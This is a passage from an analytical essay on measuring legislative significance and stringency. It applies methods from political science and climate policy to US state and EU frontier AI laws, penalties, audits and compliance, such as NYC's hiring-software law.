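Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, then showed that this answer depended on which laws were counted. The number of landmark laws drifted over the decades, which can hide or mimic an effect of divided government. After adjusting for the drift, they found that under divided government Congress passed about 30% fewer laws that people at the time considered landmarks, but significantly more of the laws that only later historians singled out. Combining the two groups had hidden both effects.

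They also sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four classes. The top class closely matched Mayhew's list, and the next contained important laws that fell short of landmark status. According to Clinton and Lapinski's *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994* (2006), a law could reach the top three classes only if it appeared in CQ's almanac, the New York Times or the Washington Post, and about 13% of laws did.

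| Laws counted | Change under divided government |
| --- | --- |
| Mayhew's combined list | No clear change |
| Landmarks in the eyes of people at the time | About 30% fewer |
| Landmarks only in the eyes of later historians | Significantly more |
| Important laws below landmark status | No substantive change |
| Trivial laws | More |

Since most laws are trivial, a raw count could rise while the number of landmark laws falls. Weights can therefore change the direction of a trend as well as its size, which is a good reason to use even crude ones.

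Howell and colleagues preferred judgments made at the time, at least for studying the politics of passing laws. Someone interested in policy consequence might prefer the historians' later judgments, because the historians could see what the laws had done. Using those judgments reverses the answer, possibly because divided government favours quiet compromises whose effects become clear only later, but the lists alone cannot show this.

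Later work has mostly supported a modest negative effect of divided government on important legislation. Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer (2018), in *Divided government and significant legislation*, extended the history to 1789–2010. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, Schneer found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws, but only by a few each term. Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues, in *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France*, examined the full set of laws as well as the important ones, and concluded that the extra friction of divided government affects the important ones.

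Mayhew's list has two further limitations when applied to AI. He left out appropriations acts, so funding an AI safety agency would not count as an accomplishment, even though the agency might do nothing without the money. He also recognised that the number of landmark laws means little unless we know how many opportunities there were to pass them. A list of laws cannot show whether three state laws on frontier AI are nearly all that the problem needs or a small fraction of it.

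### Historians as raters

Even experts who are looking for the same thing produce very different lists. For 1981, Mayhew identified two important laws, while a later list by Stephen Stathis, of the Congressional Research Service, had those two and four more. Clinton and Lapinski's *Measuring Significant Legislation, 1877 to 1948* uses nine sources, all of which cover the Congresses that sat between 1919 and 1925. Of the 1,832 laws those Congresses passed, 1,729 appeared in none of the sources, and no law appeared in more than seven.

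Simply adding up the lists' mentions of a law would give every mention equal weight, although some authors have much stricter standards than others. One book of landmark laws includes only 16 from a 72-year period, so inclusion in it means more than a mention in an annual review. Agreement among sources may also show only that a law was certainly important, not how important it was.

Clinton and Lapinski dealt with this by borrowing a statistical model from educational testing. The model uses students' answers on the same test to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty, neither of which can be observed directly. In their version, laws replace students, and each newspaper, journal or historian is a question that a law "passes" by being mentioned. They used 20 such raters to score 37,766 laws enacted between 1877 and 1994.

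The model gives each law a hidden significance, z. A rater sees z imperfectly and mentions the law if its apparent significance exceeds the rater's personal threshold, τ. The chance of a mention is

P(mention) = F((z − τ) ÷ σ)

where σ measures how noisy the rater's judgment is, and F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The computer looks for the values of z, τ and σ that best explain who mentioned what. Raters whose periods overlap link the eras together, so the model can compare laws from the 1880s with laws from the 1980s even though few raters covered both.

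A 1967 law that extended the life of the US Civil Rights Commission has an estimated significance of −0.145. At the published estimates, it has about an 85% chance of reaching the top three classes of Howell and colleagues, but less than a 0.1% chance of being included in Mayhew's first sweep. For the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which scores 1.039, both chances exceed 96%. Because Mayhew's threshold is higher, inclusion in his first sweep separates these two laws much better than a place in the top three classes does.

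| Law | Estimated significance | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Rights Act of 1964 | 1.860 | 0.428 |
| Voting Rights Act of 1965 | 1.516 | 0.328 |
| Voting Rights Act Amendments of 1982 | 1.184 | 0.284 |
| Civil Rights Act of 1957 | 1.102 | 0.254 |
| Civil Rights Act of 1960 | 1.039 | 0.232 |
| Civil Rights Commission extension, 1967 | −0.145 | 0.360 |
| Relief of Mrs. Elizabeth Mason, with a one-year extension of the Commission | −1.491 | 0.598 |

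The order is very plausible, and the standard errors are an advantage over a simple list. For example, they show that the evidence is not enough to say with any confidence whether the 1964 or the 1965 act ranks higher.

These scores cannot go straight into a weighted sum, however, because the scale has no natural zero. A law with a score of −1.491 would wrongly cancel out most of the Voting Rights Act. A researcher first has to convert the scores into positive weights, and the results depend heavily on the conversion. Using e to the power of z gives the 1964 act about 29 times the weight of the Mason law, while using 10 to the power of z gives it about 2,200 times the weight. Both conversions preserve the order of the laws, and the raters' judgments give no reason to prefer either.

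No rater mentioned 90% of the laws. Clinton and Lapinski scored these laws using features that tended to go with significance among the rated laws, such as the number of pages about the law in the Congressional Record and whether the two chambers needed a conference committee to settle their differences. Doubling the number of pages adds about 0.44 to a law's predicted score, which is more than the gap between the 1964 and 1965 acts. For most laws, then, the estimated significance largely measures how much attention Congress gave them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights to separate attention from consequence.

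### When coverage stands in for effect

All of these methods infer importance from what journalists or experts chose to write about. Clinton and Lapinski tried to define significance more precisely, decided that it was probably impossible, and settled on laws that a reputable chronicler considered noteworthy. They admit that "notable" would be a more accurate word than "significant". Mayhew also acknowledged that a law can get coverage because it is controversial, whatever it changes. Clinton and Lapinski give the example of a 1989 act against flag burning, which mattered a great deal to many people but affected few people's daily lives.

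They argue that lawmakers are more likely to fight over laws that are innovative and consequential, so very few notable laws are banal. This seems right for the laws at the top of the list, but it is weaker evidence of how many consequential laws the chroniclers missed. For example, a dull clause that lets a regulator inspect AI companies' computers could have a larger effect than a ban that gets a month of news coverage.

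Comparisons with other measures give both kinds of weighting some support. In North Carolina, a policy research centre ranks state legislators by surveying people's opinions of their effectiveness. The state version of the Legislative Effectiveness Score explains about 46% of the variation in those rankings, compared with about 25% for the share of a member's bills that become law. Clinton and Lapinski added up the significance of the top 500 laws for each Congress, and the totals had a correlation of 0.94 with each of Mayhew's sweeps. The totals also peaked during the New Deal of the 1930s and the Great Society programmes of the 1960s, as most historians would expect.

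But the North Carolina rankings measure politicians' reputations, and the model's scores correlate highly with Mayhew's two sweeps partly because those sweeps were among its 20 raters. None of these tests compares a score with what companies or agencies did after a law passed.

Clinton and Lapinski also tested whether their raters were all judging the same quality. Their model classified 98.6% of the ratings correctly, and adding a second quality barely improved the fit. But raters mention so few laws that guessing "no mention" every time would be right about 98% of the time. In a separate test, the two qualities differed detectably for only 3% of all laws, but for 25% of the laws that at least one rater had mentioned. Clinton and Lapinski attribute some of that increase to a technical restriction in the test.

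Even a perfect result would not rule out a shared bias. The model assumes that raters make independent mistakes, which tend to cancel out when there are enough raters. If all 20 raters notice controversial laws more readily, their agreement will make the estimates look precise even though they are wrong. Some of the raters also depend on one another, since Howell and colleagues used Mayhew's list to build their classes, and Stathis's list extends one he had helped write.

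### Rating laws that are only months old

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 are too recent for historians to have judged them. Even the Legislative Effectiveness Score can't be calculated until a Congress ends, because until then a bill can still advance or become significant through further coverage.

For now, a researcher would have to rely on judgments written at the time. Clinton and Lapinski's approach could work, with law firms, legislative trackers and specialist newsletters as the raters. Their thresholds for mentioning a bill would range from very low, for a firm that sends clients a note about every AI bill, to high, for a newsletter that picks three laws a year. These raters read one another, though, so twenty of them might provide little more information than five.

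A rise in general interest in AI could also distort the ratings. If editors want more AI stories in 2026 than they did in 2019, a similar bill could more easily get the two mentions it needs. Clinton and Lapinski looked for a related problem, in which annual reviews exaggerate minor laws to fill space in quiet years, and found no sign of it. One journal mentioned only three laws from the Congress of 1887–89 but 30 from the one that sat during the First World War. Their check did not cover the effect of a boom in interest in a single subject.

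Waiting for historians to rate laws may not solve the problem for catastrophic risk. If an AI law prevents a disaster, a historian may see only administrative records and an uneventful decade, but if a disaster happens despite the law, the law will probably appear in every history of the period. Retrospective ratings could therefore favour laws that failed over laws that worked.

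## Weighting a law by what its text requires

A researcher who cannot wait for historians can read the statute itself and score its stringency, meaning how much its text demands. Stringency has five main parts:

- who the law covers;
- what they must do;
- who checks that they do it;
- what a breach costs;
- what money the law provides for running it.

These parts depend on one another, so adding their scores can mislead. Suppose a rater scores each part from 0 to 1 and gives a law 0.9 on four parts but 0 on the fifth, checking, because no agency is assigned to do it. The average is 0.72, which looks strong, but multiplying the scores gives zero. The right score is probably between the two, because many companies obey laws even when nobody checks, and employees or journalists sometimes expose those that don't.

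Multiplying makes more sense for fines. The expected cost of a breach is p × F, where F is the fine and p is the chance that the state detects the breach and wins its case. If F is $1 million and p is one in ten, the expected cost is $100,000, and a company that cared only about money would break the law whenever compliance cost more than that. Raising p to one in two, perhaps through an annual audit, would deter such a company as much as raising the fine to $5 million.

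### How climate researchers moved beyond counting

Governments have adopted thousands of climate measures, from carbon taxes to leaflets about home insulation. Researchers in this field call the number of measures in force "density" and how much each one requires "intensity". Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert (2015), in *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*, combined the two in an Index of Climate Policy Activity and applied it to Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom.

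They start by listing a country's climate policy instruments. A coder then scores each instrument from 0 to 1 on six points:

- objectives: whether it sets a target, and how ambitious the target is;
- scope: how much of the sector it covers;
- integration: whether it belongs to a wider package of measures;
- budget: how much money it commits;
- implementation: whether it establishes procedures, responsibilities and sanctions;
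- monitoring: whether anyone has to track the results.

The average of the six scores is the instrument's intensity, and the sum of all the intensities is the country's index. This is a weighted sum in which every weight lies between 0 and 1. With invented scores, a carbon tax and an awareness campaign might compare like this:

| | Carbon tax | Awareness campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | 1.0 | 0 |
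| Scope | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Integration | 0.5 | 0 |
| Budget | 0 | 0.2 |
| Implementation | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Monitoring | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Intensity | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A country with five such campaigns has five times as many policies as a country with only the tax, but a lower index, 0.5 against 0.7. The index's ranking is surely closer to the truth.

Three more campaigns would put the first country ahead on the index too, at 0.8, but few people would accept that eight campaigns do more than a broad carbon tax. No instrument can score above 1, so ten campaigns always score as much as the most demanding law possible. The tax also scores nothing for budget, because it raises money instead of spending it. Most AI safety laws would lose points on budget too.

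The OECD relies less on coders' judgement. *The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework* (Nachtigall and colleagues, 2022) describes its method, which covers 56 policy instruments and other climate actions. Wherever possible, the researchers collect a measured level for each policy, such as the tax on a tonne of carbon dioxide. They score this level from 0 to 10 according to where it falls among the levels for all countries and years in the data. They then average the scores within groups of policies, and average the groups, using equal weights.

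This method makes scores easier to check, because two coders who disagree about how ambitious a carbon tax is should still agree on its rate. But weighting policies equally is a choice, and it means that tightening a minor policy raises a country's score as much as tightening a major one in the same group, if both move equally far up their scales.

For AI, the larger problem is that a 10 means only "as strict as the strictest policy in the data". If the data covered only the three state frontier laws, Illinois would score 10 for checking because it alone requires audits. If another country then stationed permanent inspectors inside AI companies and its policy were added to the data, Illinois's score would fall even though its law had not changed. No one could learn from either score whether an annual audit is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Climate researchers can at least compare their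 scores with measured emissions, but AI researchers have no similar yearly measure of catastrophic risk.

### AI laws that a count misreads

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI act that required risk management programmes and impact assessments, and imposed a duty of care. In May 2026 its governor signed SB 189, which repealed that act before it took effect and replaced it with rules on notice and disclosure, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). SB 189 added one to a running count of Colorado's AI enactments, even though it weakened the state's requirements.

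Tennessee enacted two chatbot laws in the same session. SB 1493 makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI for purposes such as providing emotional support. It also lets people sue for $150,000 in damages and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain a model. The other law, SB 1700, commissions a study. Engine, which lobbies for startups and dislikes the felony law, may describe that law's reach unfavourably, but even a sympathetic reader would have to give the two laws very different weights.

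Stringency also needs to be weighted by relevance. SB 1493 carries prison sentences, which California's SB 53 does not, so it could easily score higher on penalties. But it concerns what chatbots may do in conversation, so an analyst who cares about catastrophic risk would want to multiply its stringency by a small number.

Amendments can also weaken a bill without changing the count. Late changes to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended version lowers those limits to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations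 "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Counting binding words

Reading laws closely is slow, and US federal regulations fill well over 100,000 pages. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin (2017) therefore used a computer program to analyze the text for *RegData*, a database of federal regulation. The program counts five terms that usually signal an obligation or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". It also estimates how relevant each part of the regulations is to each industry, and uses this to calculate how many restrictions the industry faces.

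Counting commands improves on counting pages or rules, because a long preamble adds nothing to the count and a rule with 200 commands counts for more than a rule with two. It also lets researchers track the regulation of an industry over many years. But the method assumes that every command matters equally, much as a count of laws assumes that every law does.

The five terms give odd results when applied to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

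| Part of SB 53 | Binding words |
| --- | --- |
| Section on CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster | 14 |
| Section that establishes the civil penalty | 4 |
| Paragraph that makes large developers write, follow and publish a safety framework | 1 |

The CalCompute section depends on future funding, and most of its commands concern things like who sits on a planning group. The framework paragraph imposes probably the most important duty in the act with a single "shall". Another "shall" in SB 53 relieves companies of work by providing that a developer "shall be deemed in compliance" with the transparency-report duty if it puts the same information in a larger document.

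The program can also miss a ban because of how the ban is phrased. From 2027, Illinois's law provides that "no large frontier developer may" develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. That phrase contains none of the five terms, and the program gives the sentence a count of one only because it also mentions a "required fee".

Newer language models could presumably distinguish a ban from a committee's meeting rules. They could also score duties and penalties separately, though someone would still have to decide how much more a ban should count than a meeting rule.

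### Scoring AI instruments from 0 to 3

AGORA, the archive of AI laws, tags each document by themes such as risks and governance strategies. Tags help a researcher find the laws that use a given tool, but do not measure how strongly each law uses it. In 2026 an analyst tried to add that information for 21 AI governance instruments and posted the results on a discussion forum. The analyst scored each instrument on each of 29 risks, using this scale:

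| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No mention of the risk |
| 1 | A mention, but no operative provisions |
| 2 | Specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices |
| 3 | Specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body |

The average over all 609 combinations was 0.64. The analyst also grouped the 29 risks into eight categories, making 168 category cells. Of those, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% (about three cells) scored 3. Almost all the enforced provisions came from the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

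One analyst assigned all the scores and published the supporting excerpts and reasoning, but we can't tell how often a second rater would have agreed. The same analyst chose the instruments by hand, for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI. Adding a dozen vague international declarations to the list would lower the average score without weakening any existing rule.

The 21 instruments also include AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 for alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. The provisions in Anthropic's policy may well be more detailed, but a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, so anyone using these scores to weight laws should leave the company policies out.

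Averaging over 29 risks also lowers the scores of laws that concentrate on a few of them. A statute that scored 3 on five risks and 0 on the other 24 would average 0.52, while a declaration that named all 29 but required nothing would average 1. The state frontier laws concentrate on catastrophic risk in this way.

A company has to obey every law that applies to it, so the highest score for each risk may be more informative than the average. If one of 21 instruments has an enforced rule on a risk (a score of 3) and the other 20 don't address it (a score of 0), the average is only 0.14, but the rule is still binding. The low average of 0.64 is therefore weak evidence that governance is inadequate. The scarcity of 3s is stronger evidence, because each risk needs at least one enforceable rule.

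### The enacted frontier laws, provision by provision

So few laws cover frontier AI that a researcher can compare them directly. The table covers the three state laws and the EU AI Act's duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
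| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, or designation by the EU |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
| Managing risk | Publish and follow a framework; review it yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 | Evaluate models; assess and reduce risks; maintain cybersecurity |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
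| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 | None in the act itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Financial regulator and Attorney General | Attorney General; emergency agency for missing disclosure statements | European Commission |
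| Money to run it | None in the act | Charges on large developers | Charges on large developers | EU budget |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the start date of the California law. The bill tracker BillTrack50 lists New York's penalties and charges, and the law firm Davis Polk describes the division of enforcement there. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the EU's thresholds and duties, and Articles 101 and 113 of the AI Act set the fines and dates.

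All three states also require developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in this report. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. California lets the developer specify that schedule, while New York requires its office to agree to it.

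Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the framework and transparency-report duties in the two states identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires the framework to describe how a developer "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them (New York State Senate, 2026). A rater using a four-point scale would give both laws the same score, but a regulator faced with a vague framework might prefer New York's wording.

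Illinois requires more than California in several rows of the table, including incident reports, audits and repeat penalties. Once all of its duties apply, it ranks higher on those points whatever weights a researcher chooses. That ranking doesn't extend to whistleblower protection. California lets an employee seek a court order against retaliation, and the company must then prove that it had legitimate reasons for its action. Illinois relies partly on its general Whistleblower Act. CSIS notes that New York dropped whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act.

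New York's advantage is its financial regulator's power to make and enforce rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. Illinois gives its emergency agency no comparable general power to make rules. A score based on today's text would miss any stricter rules that New York writes later. If it gave points for the power itself, it could also credit the state for rules that never appear.

### What the four laws leave open

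Each state requires companies to write a safety framework covering ten topics, such as how they decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but each company sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. Two companies under the same statute can therefore face quite different demands. A precise and ambitious framework also gives the Attorney General more promises to enforce, so the penalty for breaking a framework could encourage companies to write vague ones. To score the laws properly, a researcher would also need to read the frameworks.

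Illinois's audit requirement addresses only part of this problem. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and reporting duties, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or receive payment that depends on the result. But a developer with a weak framework could still pass a careful audit, because the act sets no maximum level of risk.

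The EU's four duties are also broadly worded. A code of practice describes how companies can meet them. It sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health. According to CSIS, it also calls for outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable experts. A rater who scored only the act would miss these details, but the code is voluntary, so scoring it as law would overstate what companies must do.

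CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On these estimates, the EU's main duties would reach about six times as many models as the state laws, because the EU's compute threshold is lower. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the true numbers are probably higher and the ratio could be quite different. The number of models covered is also an imperfect guide to a law's consequence, since the few largest models may account for most of the catastrophic risk.

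Penalties differ even more. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. The state could penalize a company for several violations, and the bad publicity might cost it more than the penalties. Still, a rater who scored both laws simply as "has a civil penalty" would miss the 600-fold difference between these maximums.

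A strongly worded duty still needs an equally strong penalty, as Illinois's disclosure statement shows. The ban on operating without one is worded like a licensing requirement, but the statement mainly covers ownership, addresses and contacts. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any fees owed.

Each state also lets federal rules replace some of its own. In California and New York, a developer can meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. In Illinois, complying with a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole act, but that standard must also require independent audits. These laws could therefore become stricter or weaker without another vote in the state legislature.

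A count of frontier laws also depends on which laws the researcher includes. Engine reports that Connecticut's SB 5 regulates frontier developers too, but that it also contains rules for chatbots and a programme that lets companies test AI products under relaxed requirements. Counting it would raise the number of states from three to four. A single stringency score for SB 5 would have to combine new duties with relief from existing ones, so scoring each provision separately would be more informative.

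### California's laws on AI auditors

In September 2026 California added two laws on who checks AI companies. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* lists it as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes.

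*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, called SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation. Virginia had also taken up the idea that year, and a raw count treats its HB 797 as one law, the same as SB 813, even though HB 797 only directs a commission to study whether such organisations are feasible.

The two California laws regulate the supply of auditors, and neither appears to make an AI developer hire one. On a scale that measures only what developers must do, both would score close to zero. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this date would give a young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

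However, the quality of Illinois's audits will depend on whether competent, independent auditors exist by 2028. If a California registry helps a developer or an Illinois official find them, part of the benefit of SB 813 and AB 1405 will come through another state's law. The registry would also make it easier for California to restore the audit duty later. A fair weight for the two laws therefore depends on how likely legislators are to require audits in other laws, which no rater could learn from the text of either one.

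## From enactment to effect

A law can lose most of its consequence after the governor signs it. The agency in charge may have no staff to spare or take years to write the rules. Outsiders may be unable to see who breaks the law. Legislators can also postpone, weaken or repeal it. A stringency score based on the text at signing does not measure any of this.

Over a period of T years, a fuller weight would be

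w = A + s × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T)

Here s is the law's stringency, and c₁ is the share of its requirements that companies meet in the first year only because of the law. The other c's are the same share in later years, and A covers anything that changed before the law took effect. c is normally zero in each year of delay and each year after a repeal. Leaving A aside, a strict law with s = 0.9 and c = 0.05 each year would score 0.18 over four years, while a mild law with s = 0.3 and c = 0.8 each year would score 0.96.

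For most AI laws, nobody has tried to measure c. New York City's law on hiring software is an exception.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021. It applies to employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the software.

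The audit compares how the software treats people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's "impact ratio" is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing even a very low ratio.

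Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. This law would probably score 3 on the 0-to-3 scale that an analyst applied to AI instruments, because audits and penalties back its specific duties.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how much of this a job seeker could see. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of mostly companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched for the employers' audits and notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website, LinkedIn page and Indeed page. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

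| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit online might not use such software, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Employers with no visible notice may have emailed it to applicants, which the law allows, and the students could not see those emails because they did not apply for jobs.

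The employer may also have decided that its software falls outside the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other judgments. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." They could count the employers that complied but not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

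When the students emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed.

Some employers were probably breaking the law. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post it. Employers had good reason not to post a ratio below 0.8, since it could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine. Auditors said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits did, so those audits probably overrepresent tools with higher ratios.

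In a longer search that took hundreds of hours, Gerchick and colleagues found more audits, 116 by November 2024, but these covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though some of that software would fall outside the law.

In an audit published in December 2025 and covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Agency staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's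 technology office.

The agency otherwise relied on complaints, and a spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the city had received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). The lack of complaints may not be good news, because when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% were misdirected and never reached the agency. Many applicants would also not have known that software had rejected them.

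If the agency catches at most one problem in 17, a fine of $1,500 a day has an expected cost of about $88 a day. That estimate applies only to employers that posted an audit for the agency to review, and those that posted nothing faced almost no risk.

So the law's score of 3 for its text is much too high for what it did in its first two years. But it did have some effect, since one employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City. The agency has also accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so c may rise. However, nobody can say whether the law has achieved its purpose of reducing discrimination.

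### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before the original had taken effect. A running count of enactments would have gone up at each step:

| Date | Event | Enactments so far | Days in force so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Governor signs the AI Act, to start on 1 February 2026 | 1 | 0 |
| August 2025 | A special session postpones the start to 30 June 2026 | 2 | 0 |
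| 14 May 2026 | Governor signs SB 189, which repeals and replaces the act | 3 | 0 |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 189 is due to start | 3 | 0 |

The technology industry got Colorado's AI act narrowed before it passed and then spent two years lobbying against what was left, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a legislation tracker's review of the state's AI bills. In October 2025 the governor convened a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. In March 2026 the group unanimously backed a draft replacement.

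The act also faced a federal lawsuit. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI landscape* (2026), the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then said he would not enforce the original law that summer while the replacement was pending. The act might therefore have had little effect even if the legislature had missed its deadline and let it start on 30 June.

SB 189, which repealed and replaced the Colorado AI Act, dropped the requirement to conduct impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time".

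The replacement could be delayed too. The attorney general has to adopt rules for it by its effective date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay that date.

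A president can revoke an executive order even faster, because doing so takes only a signature. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later.

Colorado's act and Biden's order would rank high on a list of important AI policies from 2023 and 2024. A weight that doesn't change over time would keep them there, even though the act never bound any company and the order no longer binds any.

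For a law that is still in force, a researcher has to estimate how long it will last. If a law has a chance r of repeal at the end of each year, it will last 1 ÷ r years on average. A law with a 10% yearly risk lasts ten years on average, and one with a 25% risk lasts four. If the second law is twice as strict and compliance is equal, its total weight is still lower, at 2 × 4 = 8 against 1 × 10 = 10. This matters for AI because the laws that demand the most of companies probably also attract the most lobbying and lawsuits, which could end them sooner.

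A weight of zero may be too low for the years after a repeal, since staff, software and habits can outlast a law. The state frontier laws, for example, use the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's revoked order.

### Effects before the start date

Companies sometimes change what they do before a law binds them. Local Law 144 took effect on 5 July 2023, and within a month Wright and colleagues had found audits from 14 employers. An audit takes time, so at least some of these employers must have hired an auditor before the city could fine anyone. Those early audits belong in A, or at least did not result from the city's enforcement.

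Colorado's act may have had similar effects. Some companies presumably began writing risk assessments in 2024 or 2025 and kept them after the duty was dropped. No one has counted these companies, so A for Colorado is a guess. The act also prompted lobbying, which cost money but did not protect consumers.

How much companies do before a law takes effect depends on whether they believe the start date. After Colorado delayed its AI law, a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to put off spending on compliance with a state AI law until a few weeks before the deadline. Illinois gives developers until 2028 to hire auditors, which leaves them plenty of time to prepare but also gives the legislature time to change its mind. Advance notice could even backfire, if a company rushes out a product before the rules apply to it.

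### What climate laws did to emissions

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, used emissions data to test the effect of 1,092 laws in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. Their "laws" included executive orders and policies of similar importance, and each counted as one. In simplified form, their main estimate is

ln(CO₂ ÷ GDP) = −0.0078 × R − 0.0179 × O + other factors

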